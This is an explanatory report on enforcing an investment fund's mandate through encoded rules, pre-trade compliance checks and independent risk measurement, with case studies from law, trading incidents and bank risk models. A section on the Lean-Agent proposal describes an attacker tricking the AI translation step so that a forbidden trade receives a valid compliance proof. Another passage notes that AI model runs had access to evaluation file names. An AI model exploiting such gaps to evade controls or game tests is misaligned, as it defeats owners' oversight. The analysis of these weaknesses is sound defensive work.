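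The figures overstate the legal disagreement because the researchers compared strings of text, so two coders could write the same rule, one in a single line and the other in two, and be counted as disagreeing. When the researchers tidied up the names and structure afterwards, the overlap in the first week rose from 4 to 40 percent for terms and from 0 to 17 percent for rules. The experiment was also very small, with three participants and different sections each week. It didn't measure how often the three programs would have decided a real case differently, which is what an owner would want to know.

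Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, did test the answers. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a tool to tell people whether the excerpt applied to their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The excerpt contains a vague phrase, "undue hardship", which American courts interpret in two ways. No court disputes the excerpt's structure, which treats each debt separately, so bankruptcy can cancel a person's medical bills but not the same person's child support.

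The researchers then tested every tool on invented debtors with several kinds of debt. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even when the team included a law student, and they tended to apply harsher standards than the law requires. The participants did not notice these errors. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape repayment by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist thought this "doesn't seem right" but accepted it as the meaning of the text. The computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students.

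The participants were students who had at most five hours, and a finance ministry would take longer and test more. Even so, the experiment suggests that having a lawyer on the team may not be enough, and that clear clauses can be coded wrongly too.

Even a careful encoder can also misread the law, test the program against that misreading, and find no errors. To look for this problem, Bae hand-coded a Korean law that determines which companies count as small or medium-sized. Bae then compared the results with the status that 1,677 listed companies had stated in their annual reports for 2015 to 2023. The two agreed in 89.1 percent of 10,901 cases, but in only 76.8 percent of those where the company's revenue was within 20 percent of the ceiling. Missing facts about ownership and earlier years probably explain much of the disagreement, and some companies may have misjudged their own status.

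Amendments caused errors too. Korea replaced its size test in 2015, and a transitional clause outside the main text let existing small companies keep their status until March 2018. Adding that clause to the program raised its agreement with the reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83 to 86 percent to between 89 and 90 percent. The Norwegian Ministry also amends its mandate often, so every encoded rule would need start and end dates.

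### The British reporting pilot

British regulators have tried to use code to make companies interpret rules the same way. Financial companies send regular reports to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England, and each company or its software supplier translates the reporting instructions into its own program. The regulators wanted to publish the instructions as code that every company could run. At a workshop in 2017, a prototype pulled the required figures from a simulated company's systems. Two pilots with seven banks followed in 2018 and 2019, according to the FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting*.

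The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* estimates that a large company spends £450,000 a year producing its mortgage reports and another £700,000 adapting to changes, excluding technology. Inconsistent interpretation of the rules was among the biggest causes of cost, and shared code should reduce it. But the project team rated the viability of a system for mortgage reports alone as low. It expected a faster return if the system covered two more areas and reused existing data standards. No product on the market met all of the team's requirements.

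The team based these estimates on limited surveys and recommended further investment. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2* mentions a planned joint review of the legal implications of writing reporting instructions as code, which presumably include whether the code or the text prevails in a dispute.

A single fund is an easier case in some ways. British reporting rules have to work for about 60,000 companies, while the oil fund has one manager and about 50 numerical limits. A shared interpretation would also save less, but the owner of a fund would be paying mainly for control. The fund would still have the same difficulty with data. Banks in the pilot's field often store the same information under several names, and code that refers to "voting shares" is useless until the fund's database has a field that means exactly that.

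### Formal verification of a trading venue

Imandra, a company whose software combines a programming language with an automated reasoning engine, has applied formal verification to the design of the Swiss bank UBS's dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display investors' orders. The SEC, the American markets regulator, fined UBS $14 million over unfairness in that design. Passmore (2024), in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*, reports that Imandra found more issues, but the paper gives no details.

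Imandra's engineers first write a mathematical model of the venue, based on the description the operator filed with regulators. They turn the relevant regulations into precise statements about the model, and the reasoning engine tries to prove each one. If a statement is false, the engine can produce a counterexample, such as a set of orders that the venue would treat unfairly. The engineers then use the model to generate tests for the real trading system and, once that system is running, compare its behaviour with the model's.

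The proofs apply only to the model. Evidence that the real system behaves the same way comes from tests and monitoring, which can miss differences. Passmore works for Imandra, so this is the company's own account of its success. Still, the method addresses a risk that a mandate's owner also faces: the manager may describe one procedure in its documents and run another.

### Translation by AI

Encoding by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, wrote Catala code for French tax law that was syntactically valid 88.8 percent of the time. Syntactically valid code follows the grammar of the language but can still compute the wrong tax.

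Newer models can do more than write valid code. Bae gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, the relevant provisions of the Korean law. The programs it wrote gave the same answer as Bae's in 98.9 percent of cases, but they matched the companies' reports in only 89.0 percent, almost the same rate as Bae's programs. Grading the model only against Bae's reading would have made its translation look nearly perfect.

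Models agree less where a text leaves room for interpretation. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine models to encode ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions. Of the 304 pairs of encodings that had enough in common to compare, about half gave different results for at least one possible case. The models saw only the text of each provision, without the guidance and case law a lawyer would consult, and several of the models now have stronger successors.

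Some of the disagreements came from the law itself. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four of the encodings allowed a company to sell such a system to the police, while four others did not because they applied the exception only to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause. An owner who used only one model would have received one of these answers without learning of the other.

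*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes the same danger in software design, where a model can choose one reading of an ambiguous requirement without flagging the ambiguity. It proposes screening each requirement before encoding it, to see whether its translation is stable. The problem is no longer limited to research, since Amazon's Bedrock service already offers to translate written policies into formal rules, according to *VERAFI* (2025).

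People could also write the rules themselves and use AI only for the inputs. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) uses handwritten Catala code for a Dutch insolvency rule and a language model that draws on earlier court judgments to help decide whether vague terms apply. For a mandate, a model could suggest whether a hotel chain counts as a real estate company and give its reasons, while fixed code applied the rules. *Know Your Limits* (2026) supports leaving the deduction to ordinary software, because it found that even when language models worked from formal logic, their verdicts differed from those of a solver, a program that draws conclusions strictly from the formulas.

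### The Lean-Agent proposal

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes combining AI translation with formal proof to control AI trading agents. The paper describes a design, the Lean-Agent Protocol, but gives no test results for the protocol itself. Compliance officers would write the limits in English. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, would then translate them into Lean, a language for mathematics with a small core program that checks proofs.

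All of this would happen before trading starts. When the agent proposed an order, another component would intercept it, add current data such as the available capital, and formulate the claim that the order meets every encoded limit. If Lean confirmed a proof of that claim, the order would go to the market. Otherwise the system would block it and record why.

Rashie and Rashi expect a check to take about 5 microseconds, a figure they borrow from Cedar, an Amazon language for deciding who may access which computer resources. Checking one access request takes much less computation than recalculating the risk of a fund with thousands of holdings, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fast simple limits can be checked.

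A proof adds little when comparing an order's value with a fixed ceiling, because ordinary code would give the same answer. Proofs are more useful for general statements about the rules. The owner might want to know, for example, that no combination of exceptions can raise the limit for a car manufacturer above 10 percent.

The proposal's example of a limit, "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital," is ambiguous. If it applies to each trade separately, an agent can use 90 percent of the capital in a day by making ten trades of 9 percent each. If it applies to the day's trades together, the second of those trades breaks it. Lean could therefore correctly confirm that the second trade complies with the translated rule when it breaks the rule the compliance officers meant.

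Rashie and Rashi identify the translation step as the main vulnerability in their proposal. An attacker who tricked Aristotle into treating a forbidden action as permitted would get a valid proof that the action complied with the mandate. Rashie and Rashi suggest a fixed table that links each term to one symbol in the code. This would stop "stake" and "holding" from acquiring different meanings by accident, but a mistake in the table would affect every order. They also suggest first running the system without the power to block anything and comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers, which would provide evidence the proposal now lacks.

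### Finding the mistranslations

An owner can ask two teams to encode the mandate independently, then use a solver to search for a case that one encoding permits and the other forbids. If no such case exists, the encodings are equivalent for every possible portfolio. Otherwise, the solver returns an example. Suppose one team applied the ownership cap to the percentage of shares held and the other applied it to the percentage of votes. The solver might return a company like the one with two share classes, where a stake of less than 10 percent of the shares carries half of the votes.

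Vernie and Grabmair used this method to compare their nine models. *Closing the Loop* reports that, outside law, researchers reached 99 percent soundness by having AI translate the same text several times and cross-checking the results. But comparison can't reveal an error that both encoders make. In a case about unfair contract terms, Vernie and Grabmair found two encodings that disagreed on the outcome but shared a separate mistake about the legal definition. Two copies of the same model, or two lawyers from the same department, are therefore a poor choice of independent teams.

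The Australian experiment also suggests that encodings are easier to compare if the teams agree on their terms first, but that every team can then get the same term wrong. A reasonable compromise is to agree on the list of inputs, write the rules separately and check the definitions by other means.

Test portfolios are one way to check the code against the mandate. People who have not seen the code decide whether each real or invented portfolio complies, and the program must reach the same answers. The French tax administration keeps private tests written by lawyers. Mlang, a modern reimplementation of the administration's income tax software, passed all 476 usable tests for 2018, according to Bae.

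Past portfolios would be a weak test for the oil fund, because most of its positions have been far from their limits, where almost any reading of the mandate gives the same answer. The test set would need invented cases near the limits, such as a stake of exactly 10 percent or a company that cancels some of its shares overnight. If an AI writes the code, it must not have access to the answers. Bae discarded a first round of model runs after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs.

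Somebody has to ask the legislators whether the text matches their intent. Few members of parliament can read code, but they can decide a concrete case. For example, should the mandate allow the fund to own 95 of a company's 1,000 voting shares if those 95 carry half of the votes? If they answer no, the Ministry needs to amend the text, even if the program implements it faithfully.

Vernie and Grabmair had a language model turn the solver's output into short stories of this kind. They did not test whether the stories matched the output, so a person would have to check them. They got 148 cases from ten provisions, far more than a parliamentary committee would want to discuss. The Ministry would have to settle most of them and pass on to the committee those that involve a choice of policy. This would give the Ministry some influence over which doubts the legislators heard about.

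Research on computer security suggests that precise descriptions of a rule's effects can help reviewers a great deal. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that works out exactly which requests an access policy allows and describes them readably. The tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39 to 93 percent on the hardest part of a task about policy changes. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models on their own explained policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough, so a chatbot's summary of a mandate's code would be a poor substitute for such a tool.

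Nobody appears to have tried this with an investment mandate. An amendment would be a natural place to start, since the same solver can compare the old rules with the new ones. Before the Storting debated the change, the Ministry could show it examples of portfolios that the amendment would newly permit or forbid.

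## Checking orders before they are traded

A program that encodes the mandate correctly protects the owner only if it runs before the fund trades. A fund that discovers in the evening that it owns 10.1 percent of a company can sell the excess the next day, but it has already broken its mandate, and the owner pays the trading costs and bears any fall in the price. The third premise of the proposal is that a pre-trade check can stop an order that would break the mandate.

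### What a compliance engine does

Asset managers run pre-trade checks with a compliance engine, a program that sits between the traders' screens and the brokers who carry out their orders. Suppose a trader at a fund the size of Norway's wants to buy two million shares in a carmaker for NOK 1 billion.

1. The engine receives the order before any broker does. It looks up the fund's holdings, current prices, the carmaker's number of voting shares and any classifications the rules need.
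2. It computes the portfolio as if the whole order had gone through, with two million more shares and NOK 1 billion less cash.
3. It evaluates every rule on this hypothetical portfolio. The equity share rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the stake in the carmaker is more likely to cause trouble.
4. It passes the order, warns the trader or blocks the order. One failed rule is enough for a block, however many others the order meets.
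5. It logs the order, the data, the version of the rules and the result. If somebody overrides a warning, it logs who did so and why.

The engine also has to compare the hypothetical portfolio with the present one. Suppose a company's buyback has pushed the fund's stake to 10.3 percent, and a trader wants to sell 0.1 percent of the company. The fund would still be above the limit at 10.2 percent, so a program that checked only the result would block the sale, even though it reduces the breach. The rule therefore needs a clause that allows any order that brings the figure closer to compliance.

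### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops the order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block warns the trader, who may go ahead anyway. Firms use soft blocks because many checks flag orders that are probably mistakes but are sometimes sensible trades. An order ten times a trader's usual size may be a typing error, or the fund may have just received a large deposit. If these checks were all hard blocks, they would hold up legitimate trades, and the firm would be tempted to set the thresholds so high that the checks never stopped anything.

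ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, recommends using both, with the soft block at a lower threshold. For the cap on voting shares, an engine might warn at 9.5 percent and block above 10. But a fund that already holds 9.7 percent would get a warning with every purchase, and traders who see the same warning every day stop reading it. ESMA therefore recommends requiring traders to do something to override a warning, such as entering the order's details again. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the American brokerage industry's own regulator, adds that staff should write down why they released an order and that a supervisor should later review those reasons.

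Some limits in the Norwegian fund work like soft blocks that a more senior person can override. Norges Bank Investment Management (2017) requires portfolio managers to stay within the limits delegated to them, but allows whoever issued those limits to approve an exception. The Ministry's limits are different, because its mandate prevails over the bank's own wherever the two conflict. An engine for this fund would need to record which authority set each limit, so that a manager who may waive an internal limit on bank shares can't also waive the Ministry's cap on votes.

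### Two orders at the same moment

The fund's largest stake under the cap was 9.7 percent at the end of 2025. If a trader orders another 0.4 percent of that company, the engine computes 10.1 percent and blocks the order.

Suppose that two desks each order 0.2 percent at the same moment. The engine checks the first order against holdings of 9.7 percent, gets 9.9 and passes it. It checks the second order against the same holdings, because the first trade has not yet happened, and gets 9.9 again. Both orders go through and the fund owns 10.1 percent, even though each check was arithmetically correct and neither trader could have known this would happen.

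The cure is to count open orders, those that the fund has sent but that have not yet traded. The condition becomes

(H + B + q) / N ≤ 0.10

H is the number of voting shares the fund holds, B the number in its open buy orders, q the number in the new order and N the company's total. For the first desk, the sum is 9.7 + 0 + 0.2, or 9.9 percent. For the second, it is 9.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 10.1 percent, and the engine blocks the order. As the first order trades, its shares move from B to H. If the first desk cancels the order, the shares leave B and the second desk can try again.

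Open sell orders don't reduce the sum, because they may never be filled. This sometimes makes the check stricter than necessary. If one desk is selling 0.3 percent while another wants to buy 0.5 percent, the purchase has to wait for the sale, even though the two trades together would leave the fund at 9.9 percent.

Counting open orders takes time because all orders in the company have to queue at one ledger. The engine must read B and add the new order to it in a single step. Otherwise both desks could read B as zero before either had added its order, and the original problem would return. Light takes about 28 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from New York to London, so a New York desk with its ledger in London waits at least 56 milliseconds for an answer. That delay is too long for a high-frequency trading firm but would hardly matter to a fund that spreads a large purchase over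 days.

A firm that can't accept the delay can divide a limit in advance. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a broker that gives a customer a credit limit of $1,000,000 across five exchanges. The broker may set and check a separate limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but may not raise one limit because the customer has left another unused. For the voting cap, the same method would split the remaining 0.3 percentage points into 0.15 for each of the two desks. The checks would be fast and the total could never pass 10 percent, but the engine would block a desk's order for 0.2 percent even on a day when the other desk bought nothing.

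The SEC also lets brokers discount open orders by the likelihood that they will trade, since some strategies cancel most of their orders. This suits a credit limit better than a legal cap. If each 0.2 percent order had an even chance of trading in full and the engine counted it at half its size, the sum would be 9.9 percent and both orders would pass. If the orders traded independently, both would trade one time in four and put the fund over the limit. Both would trade more often in a falling market, where sellers are plentiful.

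### What makes a check binding

A pre-trade check binds traders only if it meets three conditions, each harder to meet than it sounds: all their orders go through it, its data are current, and the traders can't alter it.

Orders can leave a fund by several routes. A trader may agree a large purchase by telephone, subscribe to a company's new shares, or use a second trading system that isn't connected to the engine. An external manager may buy the same company for the fund through its own systems. FINRA reports that some American firms did not check certain types of order, and that others relied on several stand-alone systems without adding up the results. Two engines that each check only one desk's orders would pass both of the 0.2 percent orders, even if each counted its own open orders correctly.

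The data have to be recent enough for the rule being checked. Holdings from the previous evening leave out everything the fund has bought since. The engine also needs an instruction for missing data, and the safe one is to block the order. If it substitutes a zero or yesterday's number, the result will look as reliable as one based on complete data.

The third condition also covers ways to get round a block without overriding it, such as changing a threshold, reclassifying a company or splitting a blocked order into pieces. Under ESMA's guidance, traders should have no way round a hard block, whether by changing its settings or by slicing the order, and any change to the settings should involve the risk and compliance departments. An engine that computes the whole portfolio catches slicing as long as it counts open orders. After one slice of 0.2 percent, the next one fails. A cap on the size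 of a single order misses slicing because it doesn't take earlier orders into account.

In the United States, the SEC turned some of this into law with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Only certain firms can trade directly on an exchange, but by 2010 some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identification code, sometimes with no checks, which the industry called "naked" access. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

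The rule requires a broker to run automated checks before orders reach the market. The checks must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, duplicate orders, and orders in securities the customer is not allowed to trade. One commenter suggested letting brokers count only completed trades toward the credit and capital limits, but the SEC required them to count orders as they are entered.

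The checks must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", because the SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled them would in effect be "policing itself". The broker may buy the software, but only from a supplier independent of the customer. Only the broker's staff may adjust a limit during the day. The broker may sign a written contract giving certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but the original broker stays responsible for those checks.

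The rule protects the broker and the market from a customer's orders. A fund like Norway's would be the customer, so the rule would not enforce the fund's mandate. A broker also sees only the orders it handles. If the fund bought 0.4 percent of a company, split equally among ten brokers, each would see a purchase of 0.04 percent and would not know that the fund already held 9.7 percent. The voting cap has to be checked where all the fund's orders can be seen together. Today that means inside the manager's own organisation, since the custodian, which holds the securities, normally learns of a trade only afterwards. An owner could still apply the SEC's principle by giving control of the engine to somebody other than the people who trade.

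### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the Market Access Rule began to apply, it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, a program that took large "parent" orders and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders.

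A technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the function on. The function had counted the shares bought for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without testing the function again. When the signal arrived, the eighth server began to send child orders and did not stop when the parent orders were complete. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

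Most of Knight's checks came before the router, where there was nothing to find because the 212 parent orders were ordinary. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The stray trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sounded no alarm and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

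Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing. While looking for the cause, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight controlled the checks itself but had them in the wrong place, and none of the charges concerned who controlled them.

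The same thing could happen to a fund. Suppose a fund holds 9.7 percent of a company. Its compliance engine approves a parent order for another 0.2 percent and passes it to an execution algorithm, which may belong to a broker. If the algorithm buys the 0.2 percent twice, the fund ends up with 10.1 percent instead of the approved 9.9. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders. Checking the running total would have stopped Knight's router as soon as each customer's order was complete.

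### Citigroup's basket order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. They typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth more than $7,000, so the order system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the bank's systems handled the basket.

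| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| An algorithm received the rest, to sell over the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
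| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader had looked at one figure to confirm the size. That figure was the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down, and the system had used minus 1 as the price. The screen therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which was what the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

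A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could override all the soft blocks at once without reading them, and did. One soft block was meant to flag baskets worth more than $100 million, but without price data it showed only that the value could not be found. A last window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

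The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. With a limit of $2 billion per stock, a basket of 349 stocks could be worth up to $698 billion without triggering that block. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London got one eleven days after the incident.

The later controls did less than they should have. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived, but Citigroup had loosened the threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. The team that normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed a strange position in a risk system and cancelled the basket about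 14 minutes after sending it.

By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4 percent from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time and never sending a trial order through all of them, and said it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018.

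A mandate check would have caught the original mistake at a fund like Norway's if it had been applied to the basket as a whole. At about 10 kroner to the dollar, selling $444 billion of shares would cut the fund's equity share from 71.2 percent to about 50, well below the minimum of 60. But the $1.4 billion that Citigroup actually sold would have passed the same check, because it is less than a tenth of a percent of the fund. That sale was 24 times too large, and a serious error like this can still comply with the mandate, so the manager needs its own checks for mistakes in addition to the owner's limits.

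### Risk that builds up over many orders

Knight and Citigroup made mistakes that somebody could recognise immediately from the totals. A fund can also reach a level of risk its owner did not want through a series of deliberate orders that are each within the limits.

Suppose a fund starts out matching its index, and its mandate lets it hold up to 0.5 percentage points more than the index in any one company. Its traders buy an extra 0.5 points of one bank, then of another, and fund each purchase by selling a little of everything else. Each bank's weekly return relative to the rest of the index has a standard deviation of 3 percent, and the correlation between any two banks' relative returns is 0.5. The first purchase raises the fund's expected relative volatility, as calculated by the formula, from zero to 0.11 percentage points. The fifteenth raises it to 1.18, and the sixteenth to 1.26,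 which exceeds the Norwegian Ministry's limit of 1.25.

All sixteen orders respect the limit on single companies. The sixteenth adds less to total risk than the first did, 0.08 points against 0.11, so a test of each order's own risk would not single it out. Only a check that recalculates the risk of the whole portfolio will stop it. The pre-trade controls that ESMA describes as mandatory for algorithmic trading are price limits, caps on an order's value and volume, and limits on messages and repeated execution. None requires a forecast of the portfolio's risk.

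Speed is less of an obstacle for this particular figure than one might expect. With 7,000 companies, the covariance matrix Σ has 49 million entries, but the engine doesn't have to go through them for every order. If an order raises the active weight of security i by d and the fund pays in cash, the new weekly variance is

a′Σa + 2d(Σa)ᵢ + d²Σᵢᵢ

The first term is the old variance. (Σa)ᵢ measures how strongly the security moves with the fund's existing deviations from the index, and Σᵢᵢ is the security's own variance. An engine that keeps these numbers in memory needs a few multiplications per order. After a trade it must update 7,000 of them, which is still quick.

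Other risk figures take longer. A manager may calculate expected shortfall by simulating, say, 10,000 possible markets and revaluing every holding in each. This is fast enough for ordinary shares, but complex derivatives can each need a long calculation, and the whole run may take minutes or hours. In that case, the fund can calculate the figure overnight and trade the next day under simpler limits, such as a cap on the total overweight in banks.

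Whether an overnight figure is good enough depends on how fast the fund's investments can change. For the Norwegian fund, each of the sixteen bank purchases would come to about NOK 106 billion, and all sixteen to NOK 1.7 trillion. No trader could buy that many bank shares in a day. But a fund can use share-index futures to move a large sum from bonds to shares within hours, so these futures would need their own immediate limit.

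The uncertainty of the forecast is harder to deal with. If the correlation between the banks were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the sixteenth purchase would bring expected relative volatility to 1.14 and the engine would pass it. Either correlation could be a reasonable estimate from the same price history, depending on how many years the analyst includes. A hard block at 1.25 would make the trade depend on that choice. A soft block, perhaps at 1.0, suits such a rough estimate better because a person can check why the figure is high before deciding. However, that person usually works for the manager, as does the analyst who chose the correlation.

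## What happens when managers measure their own risk

The analyst could bring the fund back within its limit without selling a share by setting the correlation between the sixteen banks at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The proposal's fourth premise is that someone other than the manager computes the risk figures. A second calculation costs money, so it is worth having only if managers who measure their own risk tend to err in their own favour.

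### Two ways to lower a number

Suppose a fund's expected relative volatility is 1.40. This figure is proportional to both the active weights and the forecast standard deviations of the securities. The manager can therefore report 1.25 to the owner by cutting either every active weight or every forecast by 11 percent. Cutting the weights incurs trading fees and gives up some of the extra return the manager expected. Cutting the forecasts avoids both at the time but leaves the fund's risk unchanged.

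A manager can understate risk without using false data. An analyst can estimate volatility from one year of prices or from five, and can give recent weeks more weight or treat all weeks alike. A manager who tries several of these methods and keeps the one with the lowest result can defend that method to almost any committee.

Banks provide the best evidence on what happens when managers measure their own risk. A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. The international Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed for loans, once a supervisor had approved the models. A lower risk estimate therefore lets a bank lend the same amount with less capital.

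### One borrower under two rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's gradual introduction of these rules. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the model-based approach, moving their loan portfolios to it one at a time as supervisors approved the model for each. Until then, a portfolio stayed under the older approach, which usually required capital equal to 8 percent of an unsecured company loan, however safe the company was.

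The 45 banks reported a probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within a year, for loans under both approaches, but the estimate affected capital only under the new approach. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each approach, so the researchers could compare two estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year.

The data come from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and cover 2008 to 2012. Banks' estimates of the probability of default were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected required capital. For a typical borrower with a reported probability of 0.38 percent, the correct figure would then be about 0.5 percent. A bank lending that borrower €100 unsecured would need about €6 of capital instead of €5.19.

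Actual defaults support the same conclusion. In each of the five years, borrowers with model-based loans defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, while the estimates for other loans were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more, if the formula had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of the model-based loans.

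The models distinguished borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't better than the models for loans still under the old approach did. They ranked borrowers fairly well but underestimated the overall level of risk.

The errors were also largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in a low default estimate saves more capital than the same cut in a high one. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06 percent of borrowers would default, and 0.53 percent did. Less well capitalised banks also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year.

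Part of the gap could have an innocent cause. The bank with the most optimistic view of a company may offer it the best terms and win the loan, which would leave the register with too many optimistic estimates. Behn and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap, because the banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. However, the register did not include interest rates, and the researchers could work them out for only a small part of the sample.

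### Fifteen banks and the same loans

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the risk estimates of banks that lent to the same borrower through a syndicate, a group of lenders that share one large loan. American regulators collect these estimates from each bank. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos subtracted the syndicate's median estimate from each bank's estimate.

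Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others. One bank's estimates of default probability averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above it. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported default probabilities 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 percent.

Banks with more capital might expect more defaults simply because they are more cautious. To account for this, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and found that its estimates of default risk were still lower when its capital was low. The link was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio. It was weaker for companies listed on a stock exchange, because the amount of public information about them leaves a bank less freedom in its estimate.

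They also looked at the interest rates on new loans. At banks with little capital, the default estimates explained less of the rates charged, as if the banks had set prices using information they left out of the reported risk. The study does not test the estimates against later defaults, so it shows which banks were optimistic relative to their peers but not which were right. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital.

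Most disagreement between banks is probably honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks that had rated the same syndicated loans. The default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the others. If two banks disagree about a loan and neither is consistently more optimistic, an owner has little reason to suspect either. An owner has more reason to worry if a bank's estimates fall when it needs them to.

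### Losses beyond the forecast

A bad estimate of loan defaults takes years to show, but a trading desk learns its profit or loss every evening. Banks forecast trading losses with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a given period. With a probability of 1 percent and a period of one day, the loss should exceed the forecast on one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 times a quarter. Regulators call each such day an exception.

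Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the exceptions, or days when losses exceeded the reported value at risk, of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. Exceptions are useful evidence because their frequency should not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that doubles its positions should report twice the value at risk and still have one exception in a hundred days. If exceptions become more frequent, the bank's value-at-risk forecasts are too low.

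The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to what the models implied, but the rate rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009. Their risk forecasts were therefore too high in calm markets and far too low in the financial crisis.

Because the crisis surprised all banks, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity, its shareholders' stake, fell by one standard deviation relative to its assets, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. They estimate that this increase corresponds to reporting value at risk about 20 percent too low. As a check, if daily results follow a normal distribution, losses would exceed a forecast 20 percent too low on about 3.1 percent of days, or about twice a quarter instead of 0.63 times.

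The relationship was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when accurate figures mattered most. In that quarter, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

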